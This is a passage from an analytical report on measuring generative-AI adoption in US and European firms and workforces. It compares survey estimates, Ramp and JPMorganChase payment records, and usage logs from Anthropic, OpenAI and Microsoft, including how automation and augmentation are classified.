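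People who sign up for paid online surveys may be more comfortable with new technology than others of the same age and education, and weighting can't remove that difference. But the available checks are reassuring. The survey's results are close to government figures on hours, earnings and working from home, which the researchers didn't use to select the sample. Its estimate of ChatGPT use also agrees with a survey that picks home addresses at random and includes people without internet access. People who lie about being eligible are less of a worry than in surveys of executives, because far more people qualify as workers.

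In November 2025, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their job, 35.2% had used it at least once in the previous week and 12% had used it every day of that week. By Allen's figures, the first share had grown by 9.7 points in a year and the last by 2.9. A year earlier they must therefore have been 31.0% and 9.1%. Daily users made up 29% of all users on both dates:

9.1 / 31.0 ≈ 12 / 40.7 ≈ 0.29

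By this measure, generative AI spread to more workers over the year, but the typical user didn't use it more often. This is limited evidence about depth, since a worker who used a chatbot for five minutes every day in 2024 and three hours every day in 2025 counts the same in both years. Other surveys found similar frequencies of use. Allen cites a December 2025 survey in which 33% of workers who used generative AI did so daily, and a mid-2025 Gallup survey in which 8% of all workers used AI daily.

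Growth seems to have slowed over the winter. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, puts AI use at 43% among American workers in early 2026 and about 36% among British ones. The Census Bureau's 55% for March 2026 doesn't contradict this, because that survey asked about AI in general and listed 11 tasks, which reminds people of uses they might not otherwise think of.

### Which work generative AI does

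Since August 2025, the Real-Time Population Survey has also included questions about which parts of people's work involve generative AI. A questionnaire covering thousands of possible tasks would be too long, so the researchers first ask for the worker's occupation. They then show the ten tasks that O\*NET, a government database, rates as most important in that occupation. Workers tick the tasks they regularly do, then the ones where they use generative AI. The adoption rate for a task is the share of people doing it who use generative AI for it.

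The latest results combine four rounds of the survey, up to May 2026. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but the share passes 70% in only one in six. For two out of five tasks, more than 20% of the workers who do them use generative AI, but the share doesn't pass 70% for any task. Data analysis, interpretation and writing have the highest rates, while manual work and personal services have the lowest.

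That minority may shrink. People with more experience of generative AI use it for more tasks, and workers whose jobs include one task where it is common are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers have to learn to use it only once, so after they have learned it for an obvious use, each further use takes little extra effort. If they are right, existing users will use it for more tasks even if the number of users stops growing.

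Economists often estimate AI's effects from "exposure scores", which are estimates of how much of an occupation's work AI could in principle do. Depending on the score used, they explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in actual adoption across occupations. Clerical workers use generative AI less than the scores predict, possibly because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Yet clerical jobs are the ones CFOs most expect to shrink. The two findings are compatible if firms replace clerical work with systems they install themselves, such as the wholesaler's invoice checker, rather than with chatbots that clerks choose to use. That would fit the BTOS finding that job cuts were correlated with the number of business functions using AI, not with employees' own use.

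Questions about tasks also miss some uses of AI that matter for control, because they cover only the tasks workers themselves perform. When the wholesaler's clerk stops comparing invoices because a system does it, she no longer ticks that task, and her use of AI appears to fall. A worker survey measures augmentation fairly well but will miss much of the automation and delegation that follow it.

### From 18% to 78% in steps

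Three careful surveys produced figures of 18%, 41%, 54% and 78% within two months. Allen gives five reasons for the differences: the unit each survey counts, how it weights those units, how it words the question, what the respondent knows, and which answer the respondent feels pressure to give. The AI supplement to BTOS allows rough estimates of the size of some of these effects.

| What the figure counts | Survey | Rate (%) |
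|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | BTOS | 18 |
| Workers at those firms | BTOS | 32 |
| Workers at firms whose staff used AI in their tasks in the past six months | BTOS supplement | 41 |
| Workers at firms that use large language models | Survey of Business Uncertainty | 54 |
| Workers at firms that use any AI technology | Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78 |

Weighting firms by number of workers raises the rate from 18% to 32%. Allen considers differences of this kind the most important, and the two samples do differ greatly in firm size. Firms with 250 or more workers supply 2.2% of BTOS responses but 27.4% of those in the Survey of Business Uncertainty. Still, weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 points between the lowest and highest figures. It might account for a few more if BTOS, which samples few large firms, understates how many of them use AI.

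Question wording probably accounts for more of the gap. The BTOS figure is 41% when the question covers employees' tasks over six months instead of the business over two weeks. At the other end of the table, the figure is 78% for AI of any kind and 54% for large language models. A factory that uses robots but no chatbot counts only toward the 78%. Executives also choose from a list of technologies, which gives them several chances to say yes, while BTOS asks one general question with a few examples.

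A broader definition can't explain the difference between 41% and 54%, because large language models are only one type of AI. The difference may depend on who answered the surveys. Executives should know what their firms have bought, while 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. Even if all of those firms used it, the firm-weighted rate would rise only from 18% to about 29%. Allen concludes that lack of knowledge is probably not the main cause of the differences. However, some BTOS respondents who gave a definite answer may have been wrong.

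Pressure to give the approved answer is the hardest of the five to measure. When chatbots were new and companies worried about leaks, employees had a reason to hide their use. By late 2025, executives had a reason to exaggerate theirs, since investors and boards expected them to be using AI. But executives who wanted to impress would presumably have claimed benefits too, and nine in ten said AI had not raised productivity. More than a quarter also admitted they didn't use it themselves. Widespread exaggeration therefore seems unlikely, though ticking a box to report using AI is easier than inventing a productivity gain.

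The table omits the share of workers who use generative AI themselves, which is 41%. Probably fewer than three-quarters of workers at firms that use large language models use the technology, although dividing that 41% by the 54% employed at such firms gives about that share. Some of the users work for the government or for themselves, and others use a chatbot at a firm whose executives would say it has none. Allen treats the share employed at AI-using firms as an upper bound on access to AI at work, but actual access can be higher because some employees bring their own tools.

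### Why European firms seem to use more AI

American workers use AI more than European workers do, but surveys of firms showed higher use in Europe. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes this contradiction to question wording. The main European survey, coordinated by the EU's statistics office Eurostat, shows firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. Until late 2025, BTOS asked only whether firms used AI to produce goods or services.

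The European survey also asks firms what they use AI for, so it can be used to estimate how much AI use the American question leaves out. Among EU firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production, 35% in marketing and sales, and 31% in organizing business processes. The share using AI for any purpose is therefore about five times the share using it in production (1 / 0.21 ≈ 4.8). In early 2025, about 7% of US firms reported using AI in production. Applying the European ratio, the St. Louis Fed estimated that 34% used it for some purpose, roughly the rate in the Netherlands.

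When the Census Bureau broadened its question that November, it found a rate of 17%, half of what was predicted. The true shortfall is larger, because production use had reached 10% by then, which would raise the prediction to 45%.

Firm size explains little of this. The European survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, but excluding them from BTOS barely changes the American rate. The St. Louis Fed considers the list of technologies more important, and the BTOS supplements, which cover more technologies and functions, do show higher rates. In the latest supplement, however, workers used AI in their tasks at only 23% of firms, still far below the prediction.

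Part of the remainder may come from the prediction itself. If American adopters used AI in production at the same rate as European adopters, about a fifth of them would have said yes to the old question. But 10% of firms said yes to the old question and 17.3% to the new one, so the old question apparently captured more than half of adopters. If many American firms counted office work as production, as law firms had reason to, multiplying their answers by five counts office uses twice. The prediction also applies the European pattern near the top of its range, since it starts from a 7% rate of production use that only Austria and Sweden exceeded.

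The St. Louis Fed's main point still holds. The 5% to 7% figure that made American firms look far behind their own workers resulted largely from how the survey asked the question, so studies were wrong to use it as evidence of slow diffusion.

### How deep use goes in Britain

British estimates also vary widely. A government survey of 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 found that 16% used at least one AI technology, according to Technopolis, one of the two firms that carried it out. The Bank of England's panel of executives gave a figure of 61% in almost the same months. The Bank's figure weights firms by employment and the government's presumably counts each firm once, so the British gap resembles much of the gap between 18% and 78% in the United States. The ONS's own business survey found that use among firms with ten or more employees rose from about 12% in September 2023 to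 about 35% in June 2026.

The government repeated its survey in 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April, and on longer conversations with 50 of them. It covers whether a firm uses AI, what percentage of staff use it, how often, who decides to deploy it, and how much human input or oversight there is. Of these, oversight is closest to delegation. If the government keeps asking the same firms, or similar ones, the answers could show changes like the wholesaler's decision to let a system approve small invoices.

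British workers who use AI say they mostly use it lightly and by choice. In YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*, 32% of workers said they used AI for their job. Of these, 60% used it for "very little" of their work and only 6% for all or most of it. The most common uses were summarizing information, research and editing. Only a quarter of users said their employer made them use it. Workers who chose to use a chatbot can usually stop without asking anyone, which they can't do with a system their employer has built into how it pays invoices.

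## Records of what companies pay for AI

Payment records offer a separate check on survey figures because, unlike survey answers, they don't depend on what respondents know or how they read the question. They also show how much each firm spends on AI, a rough measure of how deeply it uses the technology. The best-known series is the Ramp AI Index, which the payments company Ramp compiles from its customers' card purchases and bills.

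### How Ramp counts adopters

Ramp's customers upload a receipt or bill for each purchase, and software identifies AI products from the supplier's name and the line items. Ramp (2026) counts a firm as an adopter in any month in which it pays for at least one AI product. These include chatbot and coding-tool subscriptions, access to models through an API, and rented computing power, according to TechInformed (2026). A single $20 subscription is enough, however large the firm. A firm that pays once a year would count as an adopter in only one month, unless Ramp spreads annual payments over the year.

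The adoption rate rose from 46.6% in December 2025 to 55.9% in September 2026. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), puts it at 56.8% in October. Growth has been uneven. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported no change in November 2025, a month before one of the largest increases of that year.

AI adoption varies widely by sector. In September 2026, the rate was 79.9% in information, 73.7% in finance and insurance, 60.9% in manufacturing, 49.9% in retail, 43.2% in construction, 42.5% in health care and 33.0% in accommodation and food. It varied less by firm size, from 50.0% for small firms to 62.5% for medium-sized ones and 65.7% for large ones. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) defines small firms as those with under 25 employees and large firms as those with 100 or more.

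The index covered about 30,000 businesses when Ramp (2025) introduced it, and it now covers more than 85,000. Part of any rise or fall in these rates may therefore come from new customers that differ from the old ones.

Ramp also revised its method in June 2026 to capture more of what large companies pay OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The revision barely changed the overall rate for September 2025, which went from 43.9% to 43.8%, but it changed the suppliers' shares much more. In May, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that 34.4% of Ramp's customers had paid Anthropic in April and 32.3% had paid OpenAI. The revised figures and monthly changes in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* instead imply 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI in April, so under the new method Anthropic took the lead in May.

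### Ramp's case against the Census Bureau

Ramp argued for nearly a year that the Census Bureau was undercounting AI use because its question about "producing goods or services" confused respondents and left out office work. The Bureau's own interviews supported this. Some respondents who had answered no were using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

In September 2025, 43.9% of Ramp's customers paid for AI, while 10% of firms in the Bureau's survey reported using it, a gap of 34 percentage points. When the Bureau broadened its question that November, its rate rose by six to seven points more than ordinary growth would explain. The narrower wording therefore accounted for about a fifth of the gap.

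Firm size explains another part, since Ramp's customers are larger than most US firms. Applying Ramp's September 2026 rates to the actual mix of firm sizes, and treating all firms with fewer than 50 workers as small, gives

0.95 × 50.0 + 0.026 × 62.5 + 0.024 × 65.7 ≈ 51%

The Bureau's rate that month was 23.8%. Correcting for size therefore removes about five of the 32 points that separated the two sources.

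The mix of industries explains very little of the gap. In the spring of 2026, the gap was 30 points in retail (44% against 14%), 34 points in finance and 37 points in information and technology, compared with about 31 points for all firms together. A retailer that uses Ramp is apparently much more likely to pay for AI than one that doesn't.

Bank records allow a test of this based on payments alone. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracked payments to more than 500 AI services by 4.6 million small firms with accounts at Chase, its retail bank. By December 2025, 17.7% had paid for AI at least once. JPMorganChase points out that this is close to the Census Bureau's 17.8%, but the match is partly coincidence, because the bank's figure includes self-employed people without staff and the Bureau's does not. Among firms with employees, 26.1% had paid for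 AI. That is well below the 46.6% of Ramp's customers who paid in December alone, even though the bank counted any firm that had ever paid.

Single-month figures allow a closer comparison. Chase's *Small Business Pulse* (2026) reports that about 16% of Chase's small businesses paid for AI with a Chase business card in July 2026. In August, 49.5% of Ramp's small customers paid for AI. Chase's figure leaves out payments by bank transfer or with another bank's card, and it again includes firms without staff. For the omitted payments alone to explain the gap, Chase's figure would have to miss two-thirds of all paying firms.

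Most of the difference between Ramp's figures and the Census Bureau's seems to come from who uses Ramp. Ramp acknowledges that its customers are "high-growth and tech-forward", although software startups make up less than 10% of them. Kharazian's *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (2026) found that, among them, a firm's source of funding predicts AI adoption better than its sector does, with venture-backed companies ahead across sectors. Age probably matters too. JPMorganChase found that 10% of firms founded in 2025 had paid for AI within about six months, while those founded in 2019 took 77 months to reach the same share. But age makes only a modest difference among established firms. In Chase's card data, the adoption rate was 17% for businesses five to ten years old and 13% for those at least 20 years old.

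Ramp was right about the old wording, but its own adoption rate is not a better estimate for US businesses in general, because its customers adopt AI early. Ramp expects other firms to follow them. That is plausible for cheap subscriptions but much less certain for the heavy spending of a venture-backed software company.

### Free tools and unused subscriptions

Ramp calls the criticism of its sample fair but replies that its rate may still be too low, because some businesses use AI without paying for it. Their staff may use free chatbots or personal accounts, and many programs now come with AI features built in. Ramp found only 4.3% of its customers paying Google for AI in December 2025, but warned that many more probably use Google's Gemini models at no extra charge through their office software. Ramp's data also omits purchases made on other companies' cards.

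Unpaid use may be very common. In a July 2026 survey by Chase, 83% of about 700 small business owners said they used AI, and 44% said they used it daily. The question included AI features embedded in other software, which helps explain why the 83% figure is so far above the 16% who paid by Chase card and the roughly 22% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey. The Bureau may still be missing some use, but payment records can't show how much. Ramp's index leaves out free use and has an unusual sample, and there is no reason to expect the resulting errors to cancel out.

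Payments can also overstate use, since a firm may pay for subscriptions its staff rarely open, as Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026*. Regular payments are slightly better evidence of use. In JPMorganChase's data, the share of paying generative AI users that made at least 12 payments in the year rose from 4% to 30% by 2025. Some of that rise could come from subscriptions that renewed automatically because nobody cancelled them.

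### A few firms do most of the spending

Spending per employee separates light users of AI from heavy ones. The table gives the median spending per employee for each group of Ramp customers that pay for AI, and what a firm with 120 workers would pay at the October rate.

| Group | May 2026, per employee per month | October 2026, per employee per month | Monthly bill for 120 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
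| All paying firms | $11.38 | $16.32 | about $2,000 |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 | about $96,000 |
| Top 1% | $7,449 | $10,200 | about $1.2 million |

The plumbing-parts wholesaler with twenty subscriptions at $30 a month each would pay $600 a month, or $5 per employee. A firm of the same size in the top 1% would pay about two thousand times as much, but each would count as one firm in the adoption rate.

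According to Kharazian's figures, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Total spending on AI is therefore a poor guide to what the typical firm spends. If the top 1% doubled their spending and no other firm changed its own, this revenue would rise by 80%.

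The figures for heavy spenders are also provisional. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that spending by the top 1% fell 9.7% in August 2026, from $7,976 per employee to $7,205, and discussed falling prices and engineers' summer vacations as possible causes. Ramp has since raised the August figure to $8,568, which is above the July figure in that report, so spending may not have fallen. Ramp had already revised July upward once, when late transactions came in, and October's $10,200 could change in the same way.

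Falling prices make spending harder to read as a measure of depth. AI companies charge for API use by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. In the four weeks to October 23, 2026, token spending by a sample of Ramp's customers rose 8.9%, while the number of tokens rose 37.1%. The average price per token must have fallen by about a fifth:

1.089 / 1.371 ≈ 0.79

A firm whose bill stays flat may therefore be using considerably more AI than it did a month earlier.

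Growing adoption can also hide deeper use among earlier adopters. Among JPMorganChase's small-business customers, median monthly spending by AI users fell from about $80 in 2022 to about $30 in 2025 because so many newcomers bought a cheap subscription. Firms that had started in 2019 raised their spending from roughly $50 to $90. By 2025, 63% of paying firms spent no more than $40 a month.

Ramp can now also break down AI spending by department. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending it could classify in October. The share from customer service and support rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, which Kharazian thinks may reflect chatbots that deal with customers. If a firm that already paid for coding tools added such a chatbot, the adoption rate would not change, even though AI would be handling conversations that employees used to have.

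Records of other purchases give some idea of what AI replaces. *Business Spending Report* found that freelance marketplaces' share of company spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, and that the heaviest buyers of freelance work moved to AI fastest. The second finding makes it more likely that companies replaced freelancers with AI. But the comparison starts a year before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't account for the whole decline.

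### Cancellations and second suppliers

Because Ramp counts payments every month, firms that cancel drop out of its index. The index fell from 42.5% to 42% between May and June 2025, and Holmes suggested in *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions* that some companies had started looking for the cheapest chatbot. The index shows only the net result of firms starting and stopping. To measure cancellations directly, Ramp (2024) followed new buyers over time. Of the businesses that first paid a leading AI supplier in 2022, 42% were still paying the same one 12 months later, compared with 70% of those that started in 2023.

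Anthropic's rise looks like a story of switching, but most of it came from firms that added a supplier. Between December 2025 and March 2026, its share of Ramp's customers rose from 16.7% to 30.6%, while OpenAI's slipped only from 36.8% to 35.2%. The minimum overlap follows from simple arithmetic. If 50.4% of firms paid for any AI in March, the share paying both companies was at least

30.6 + 35.2 − 50.4 = 15.4%

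That is 31% of the firms paying for AI, up from at least 15% in December. By October, at least half of paying firms bought from both under the revised method.

Firms with two suppliers can move work between them quickly. Anthropic's share of token spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5% in the four weeks to October 23. Such firms depend less on any one AI company, but they may depend just as much on AI. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 96.4% of customers using platforms with hundreds of models, including cheap Chinese ones, also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. These customers' median spending per employee was about 23 times that of the typical paying firm.

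### Does AI work on Sundays?

Payment data could also help measure delegation if they distinguished AI that people direct from AI that runs by itself. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for this difference in the days on which businesses use tokens. AI agents working around the clock would spread their token use evenly across the week, so Sunday would account for a seventh (14.3%). Sunday's actual share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

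This is good evidence that agents writing software day and night don't yet account for much business use. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* describes the firms in the token data as slightly more technical than Ramp's other customers, which makes the evidence stronger. The same data are much weaker evidence that people supervise the AI's work, because an employee can start a task on Tuesday morning and never check the result. Many automated systems also follow the working week because the people and companies they deal with do. The wholesaler's suppliers send their invoices from Monday to Friday, so a system that approved them all without a clerk would also be nearly idle on Sundays.

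## Usage logs from AI providers

Payment records can show that the wholesaler bought AI in April, but not what anyone did with it. The companies that sell AI have logs of each user's prompts and the model's responses. Anthropic and OpenAI turn these logs into statistics about how people and firms use their products. There are millions of conversations, too many for people to read, so an AI model classifies each one by topic. Microsoft uses data from people's computers to estimate how many use AI at all.

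### From one conversation to a statistic

Anthropic has published its Economic Index since 2025. The January 2026 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), draws on random samples of a million conversations from Claude.ai, the chat service, and a million records from the API, all from one week in November 2025. The chat sample covers only the free plan and the two paid plans for individuals, so it leaves out subscriptions that companies buy for their staff. According to a footnote in a later edition, the API sample leaves out businesses that reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

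Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing clerk has a personal Claude account. She pastes in a supplier's invoice and the matching order and asks where they differ. If her conversation is randomly selected, Claude, rather than a researcher, reads an anonymized transcript and answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. Anthropic's system for protecting users' privacy is called Clio, according to the documentation of *aieconindex*, a software package for downloading the Index's data. The researchers see only totals, and they leave out any task with fewer than 15 conversations.

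Claude then matches the conversation to one of the occupational tasks in O\*NET, in this case presumably a clerical task about comparing suppliers' bills with orders. The match is based on the work rather than the person's occupation, so a plumber checking his own bills would add to the same clerical total.

Next, Claude decides how the user worked with it. It chooses among five types of interaction, which Anthropic sorts into automation and augmentation.

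| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

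The clerk's request is directive, so it counts as automation. If she had compared the papers herself and asked Claude to check her list, it would be validation, which counts as augmentation. Automation and augmentation are harder to tell apart when a conversation has several rounds. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation, is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. A slightly more involved exchange about the same email could be task iteration, which counts as augmentation.

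Finally, Claude estimates how long the work would have taken a person, whether the work succeeded, and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much the AI was allowed to decide by itself. The totals combine a million conversations, including the clerk's.

### Chat and the programming interface

The table shows how two of the Index's main measures have changed since the first edition. Anthropic first covered the API in the third edition, with data from August 2025.

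| Data from | Ten most common tasks, chat (%) | Ten most common tasks, API (%) | Automation, chat (%) | Automation, API (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21 | – | 41 | – |
| August 2025 | 23 | 28 | 49 | 77 |
| November 2025 | 24 | 32 | 45 | about 75 |
| February 2026 | 19 | 33 | about 44 | sharply lower |

The 77% comes from the September 2025 edition, in which Anthropic first compared business use with chat. The 44% is an estimate of what remains in chat after subtracting the 53% that PPC Land reports for augmentation in February and the about 3% of conversations that fitted neither group in November.

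Anthropic (2026) reports in its March edition that chat use spread over more tasks between November and February, but almost all the tasks had appeared in earlier samples. The spread is therefore weak evidence of deeper diffusion. Part of the change came from coding, which moved from the chat service to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a system that carries out many steps by itself). The sample also covered only seven days, so short-term events could easily affect it. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, and Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements brought in many first-time users that week.

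The automation share in chat has risen by only about three points in 13 months, with a peak in between. Chance can't explain the peak, because with a million conversations the standard error is tiny:

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05 points

Labeling is a more serious source of error. Between August and November, Anthropic switched the model that labels the conversations from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Appel and colleagues say that such changes tend to have modest effects, but the fall from 49% to 45% was small enough that the new model could have produced all of it by labeling four conversations in a hundred differently. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have caused the fall by encouraging people to work with Claude more collaboratively.

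News coverage of the January edition focused on chat. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that AI was "mostly helping" people do their jobs. That agrees with what firms told the Census Bureau, but it is a strong conclusion to draw when 52% of chats were augmentation and 45% were automation, especially since only 46% of chats were for work. In the API sample, 74% of records were for work and about three-quarters were automated. The two samples can't be combined into one automation rate, because Anthropic drew a million records for each, regardless of how much chat and API traffic there actually was.

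The sharp fall in API automation by February is harder to interpret. The same edition describes coding as moving from chat into "more automated workflows" in the API, which should have raised the automated share. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, which is plausible given how Anthropic counts agents' work. Claude Code splits a job into many small calls to the model, and each call is recorded separately, with no link to the others. A call from the middle of a long session could look like collaboration when Claude classifies it without seeing the rest.

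A few such jobs could change the share considerably. Suppose 75 of 100 records are automated, and one coding job adds 50 more, of which Claude labels 20 as automated. The share falls to

(75 + 20) / (100 + 50) ≈ 63%

even though no business has taken any work back from AI.

The kinds of work in the API data are probably more informative than the automation share. In November, correcting software errors made up a tenth of records. Office and administrative tasks made up 13%, up three percentage points since August, and building and maintaining invoice-processing systems alone accounted for 0.24%, or about 2,400 of the million records. By February, the share of workflows that find sales leads and draft messages to them had at least doubled, as had the share of those that monitor financial markets and propose trades.

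More experience with Claude doesn't seem to make people automate more, contrary to what Anthropic had expected. In February, people who had signed up at least six months earlier gave fewer directive instructions and worked with Claude more iteratively than newer users did. Their success rate was also about four percentage points higher, after adjusting for task, model, country and type of use. Some of the difference may arise because people who got little out of Claude had stopped using it and so weren't in the data.

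### Heavy and typical users of ChatGPT

OpenAI knows more about its users' jobs, because some companies record job titles when they set up ChatGPT Enterprise. Chatterji and colleagues used these titles to study 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organizations, six months after each had adopted the product. Early-career workers sent by far the most messages per user. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question* that the most senior staff sent the fewest. Many surveys rely on executives to judge AI's benefits, so they are asking people who have less experience using it than their junior staff.

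Use was broad as well as uneven. TechInformed reports that in a given week, more than half of active users used ChatGPT for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. This range of tasks is compatible with the Census Bureau's finding that most adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions, because a single function can include many tasks and organizations that buy ChatGPT Enterprise are not typical adopters.

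OpenAI also publishes comparisons of heavy and typical users, but it changes the definitions almost every time, so the ratios can't be combined to show a trend. OpenAI (2025) reported that workers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median employee. In May 2026, OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* compared firms instead and found that those at the 95th percentile used 3.5 times as much "intelligence" per worker as typical firms. Differences in the number of messages explained only 36% of that gap. In August, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reported that the top 10% of firms used 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as the middle 10%.

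*Enterprise signals* contains one consistent comparison, in which the gap between the top and middle firms grew from 2.6 times in January to 8.3 times in June. OpenAI describes this as leading firms pulling away, but it ranks the firms again every month, so the top group in June may contain different firms than in January.

The gap also measures how heavily people use the product, not how far AI has spread within a firm. Suppose the wholesaler has three ChatGPT users, each producing 8.3 times as many tokens as a typical user, while a typical firm of the same size has 60 typical users. The wholesaler would produce as many tokens as about 25 typical users, less than half the other firm's total, but would still rank as a "frontier firm".

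Agents probably account for much of the widening. In June, Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, generated 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT together. Chatterji and colleagues say ChatGPT accounted for the overwhelming majority of use in their data, which end in March. The two samples differ, but the comparison still suggests that the kind of AI firms use changed rapidly. Agents' share of the work may have been smaller than 64%, because they can write and revise long files to complete one request, and OpenAI acknowledges that a short answer may be worth more than a long one.

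Agents are also spreading beyond engineers. Between February and the summer, the number of enterprise staff using Codex each week grew fivefold in engineering, 41-fold in sales and 108-fold in legal departments. OpenAI doesn't give the starting numbers, so lawyers may now use Codex widely, or most legal departments may still have no users.

### Microsoft's estimate for every US county

Microsoft uses a simpler measure, the AI User Share, which is the share of working-age people who actively use AI. In *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) put it at about 31% for the United States and estimate it for each of 3,143 counties and similar areas. They use telemetry, the records that software sends back to its maker, mostly from desktop and laptop computers. The data cover ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as Microsoft's own Copilot, so a person who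 switches between them still counts. To exclude bots and passing visitors, they count only people who use AI for at least 90 minutes in a month.

Many counties have too few users for a reliable estimate. Harding County, New Mexico, for example, has 635 inhabitants. Misra and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that borrows information from other places. In simplified form, it is

log-odds of AI use = national baseline + age and urbanicity + state + neighboring counties + random local difference

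The more data a county has, the closer its estimate stays to its own telemetry. Suppose 30% of the observed users in a small county use AI, but the rate expected from its age structure, state and neighbors is 16%. The log-odds of these two rates are −0.85 and −1.66. If the county's own data get a weight of only 10%, the blended value is

0.1 × (−0.85) + 0.9 × (−1.66) ≈ −1.58

which corresponds to an AI User Share of about 17%. With a weight of 90%, the estimate would be about 28%. (The weights are invented, and the real model estimates all the counties together.)

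Misra and colleagues use a simpler calculation, based on age and state, to replace the estimates for 268 counties where the location data look unreliable. They then adjust for access to computers, smartphones and broadband. Finally, they multiply all the rates by the same factor so that the population-weighted average equals Microsoft's national figure of 31%. The county estimates therefore can't be used to check that figure independently.

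The AI User Share was 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.8% in counties with smaller towns and 16.2% in rural ones. Among counties with at least 10,000 working-age residents, 13 of the 15 with the highest AI User Share have an unusually large proportion of people aged 18 to 24, and many are college towns.

To test the model, Misra and colleagues removed one state at a time and predicted AI use in its counties from the rest of the country. The predictions differed from the full model's estimates by two percentage points on average. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how close the predictions are to actual AI use, which nobody has measured by county. The test also covered only counties with more than 10,000 regular users, where the model is least needed. In a separate test in the five largest states, using information from neighboring counties improved predictions in three but not in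 Texas or New York.

The size of the rural gap depends partly on these choices. A small rural county with little data gets an estimate close to the typical rural rate, and the adjustment for computers and broadband probably lowers it further. The method alone probably doesn't explain a gap this wide, but the rate for any one small county is mostly an informed guess. The figures also combine work, study and personal use, so a high rate in a college town may reflect use by students more than by employers.

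### What the providers know and what they gain

Logs record almost exactly how often people use a product and how much text it generates, but they are much less reliable evidence about the economy because each company mainly sees its own customers. For example, Forlini notes that the volume of text from ChatGPT Enterprise stayed flat from about October to December 2025, while Claude Code was becoming popular with companies. OpenAI's logs can't show whether its customers had stopped expanding their use of AI or were giving the additional work to a competitor.

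Inferring people's jobs from their tasks can be misleading. In the newest edition of its Index, from June, Anthropic (2026) linked the logs of about 9,700 users to their survey answers. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers were apparently using Claude to write, analyze data or program, which the Index counts under other occupations. Linking surveys to logs is a good way to correct this, but the respondents were far from typical workers. About 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women.

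The labels have had limited testing. Appel and colleagues compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of chats whose users had sent feedback, which gave Anthropic permission to read them. For the API, they used internal and artificial data. They claim only that the measures are directionally accurate. The limited testing matters most where Claude grades its own work, as in the finding that 67% of chats and 49% of API records were successful.

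Both companies also benefit from particular results. A high augmentation share reassures workers and legislators, and a growing gap between "frontier" and typical firms gives companies a reason to buy more AI. *Enterprise signals* offers customers a benchmark of their own use and suggestions for using more features. The ChatGPT Enterprise study discloses that OpenAI paid two of its five researchers, both business-school professors, as contractors.

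Still, the companies have published findings that don't help them. Anthropic reported the jump in automation in August 2025. Chatterji and colleagues found no significant relationship between a firm's revenue per employee and how intensively its staff used ChatGPT. Forlini presents this as evidence that the financial return on AI remains unclear, but the revenue figures date from before the firms adopted ChatGPT, so they can't show whether it later raised revenue. Anthropic has also let three outside research groups design their own studies of its aggregate data, which gives it less control over the questions, but it still controls the logs.

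### Automated tasks and delegated decisions

The logs can count a task as automated even if nobody has delegated a decision. Appel and colleagues give the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French. It counts as automation because Claude does the whole task, but it leaves Claude very little to decide. They therefore measure autonomy separately. In November 2025, API use was far more automated than chat, but Claude had less autonomy in it on average.

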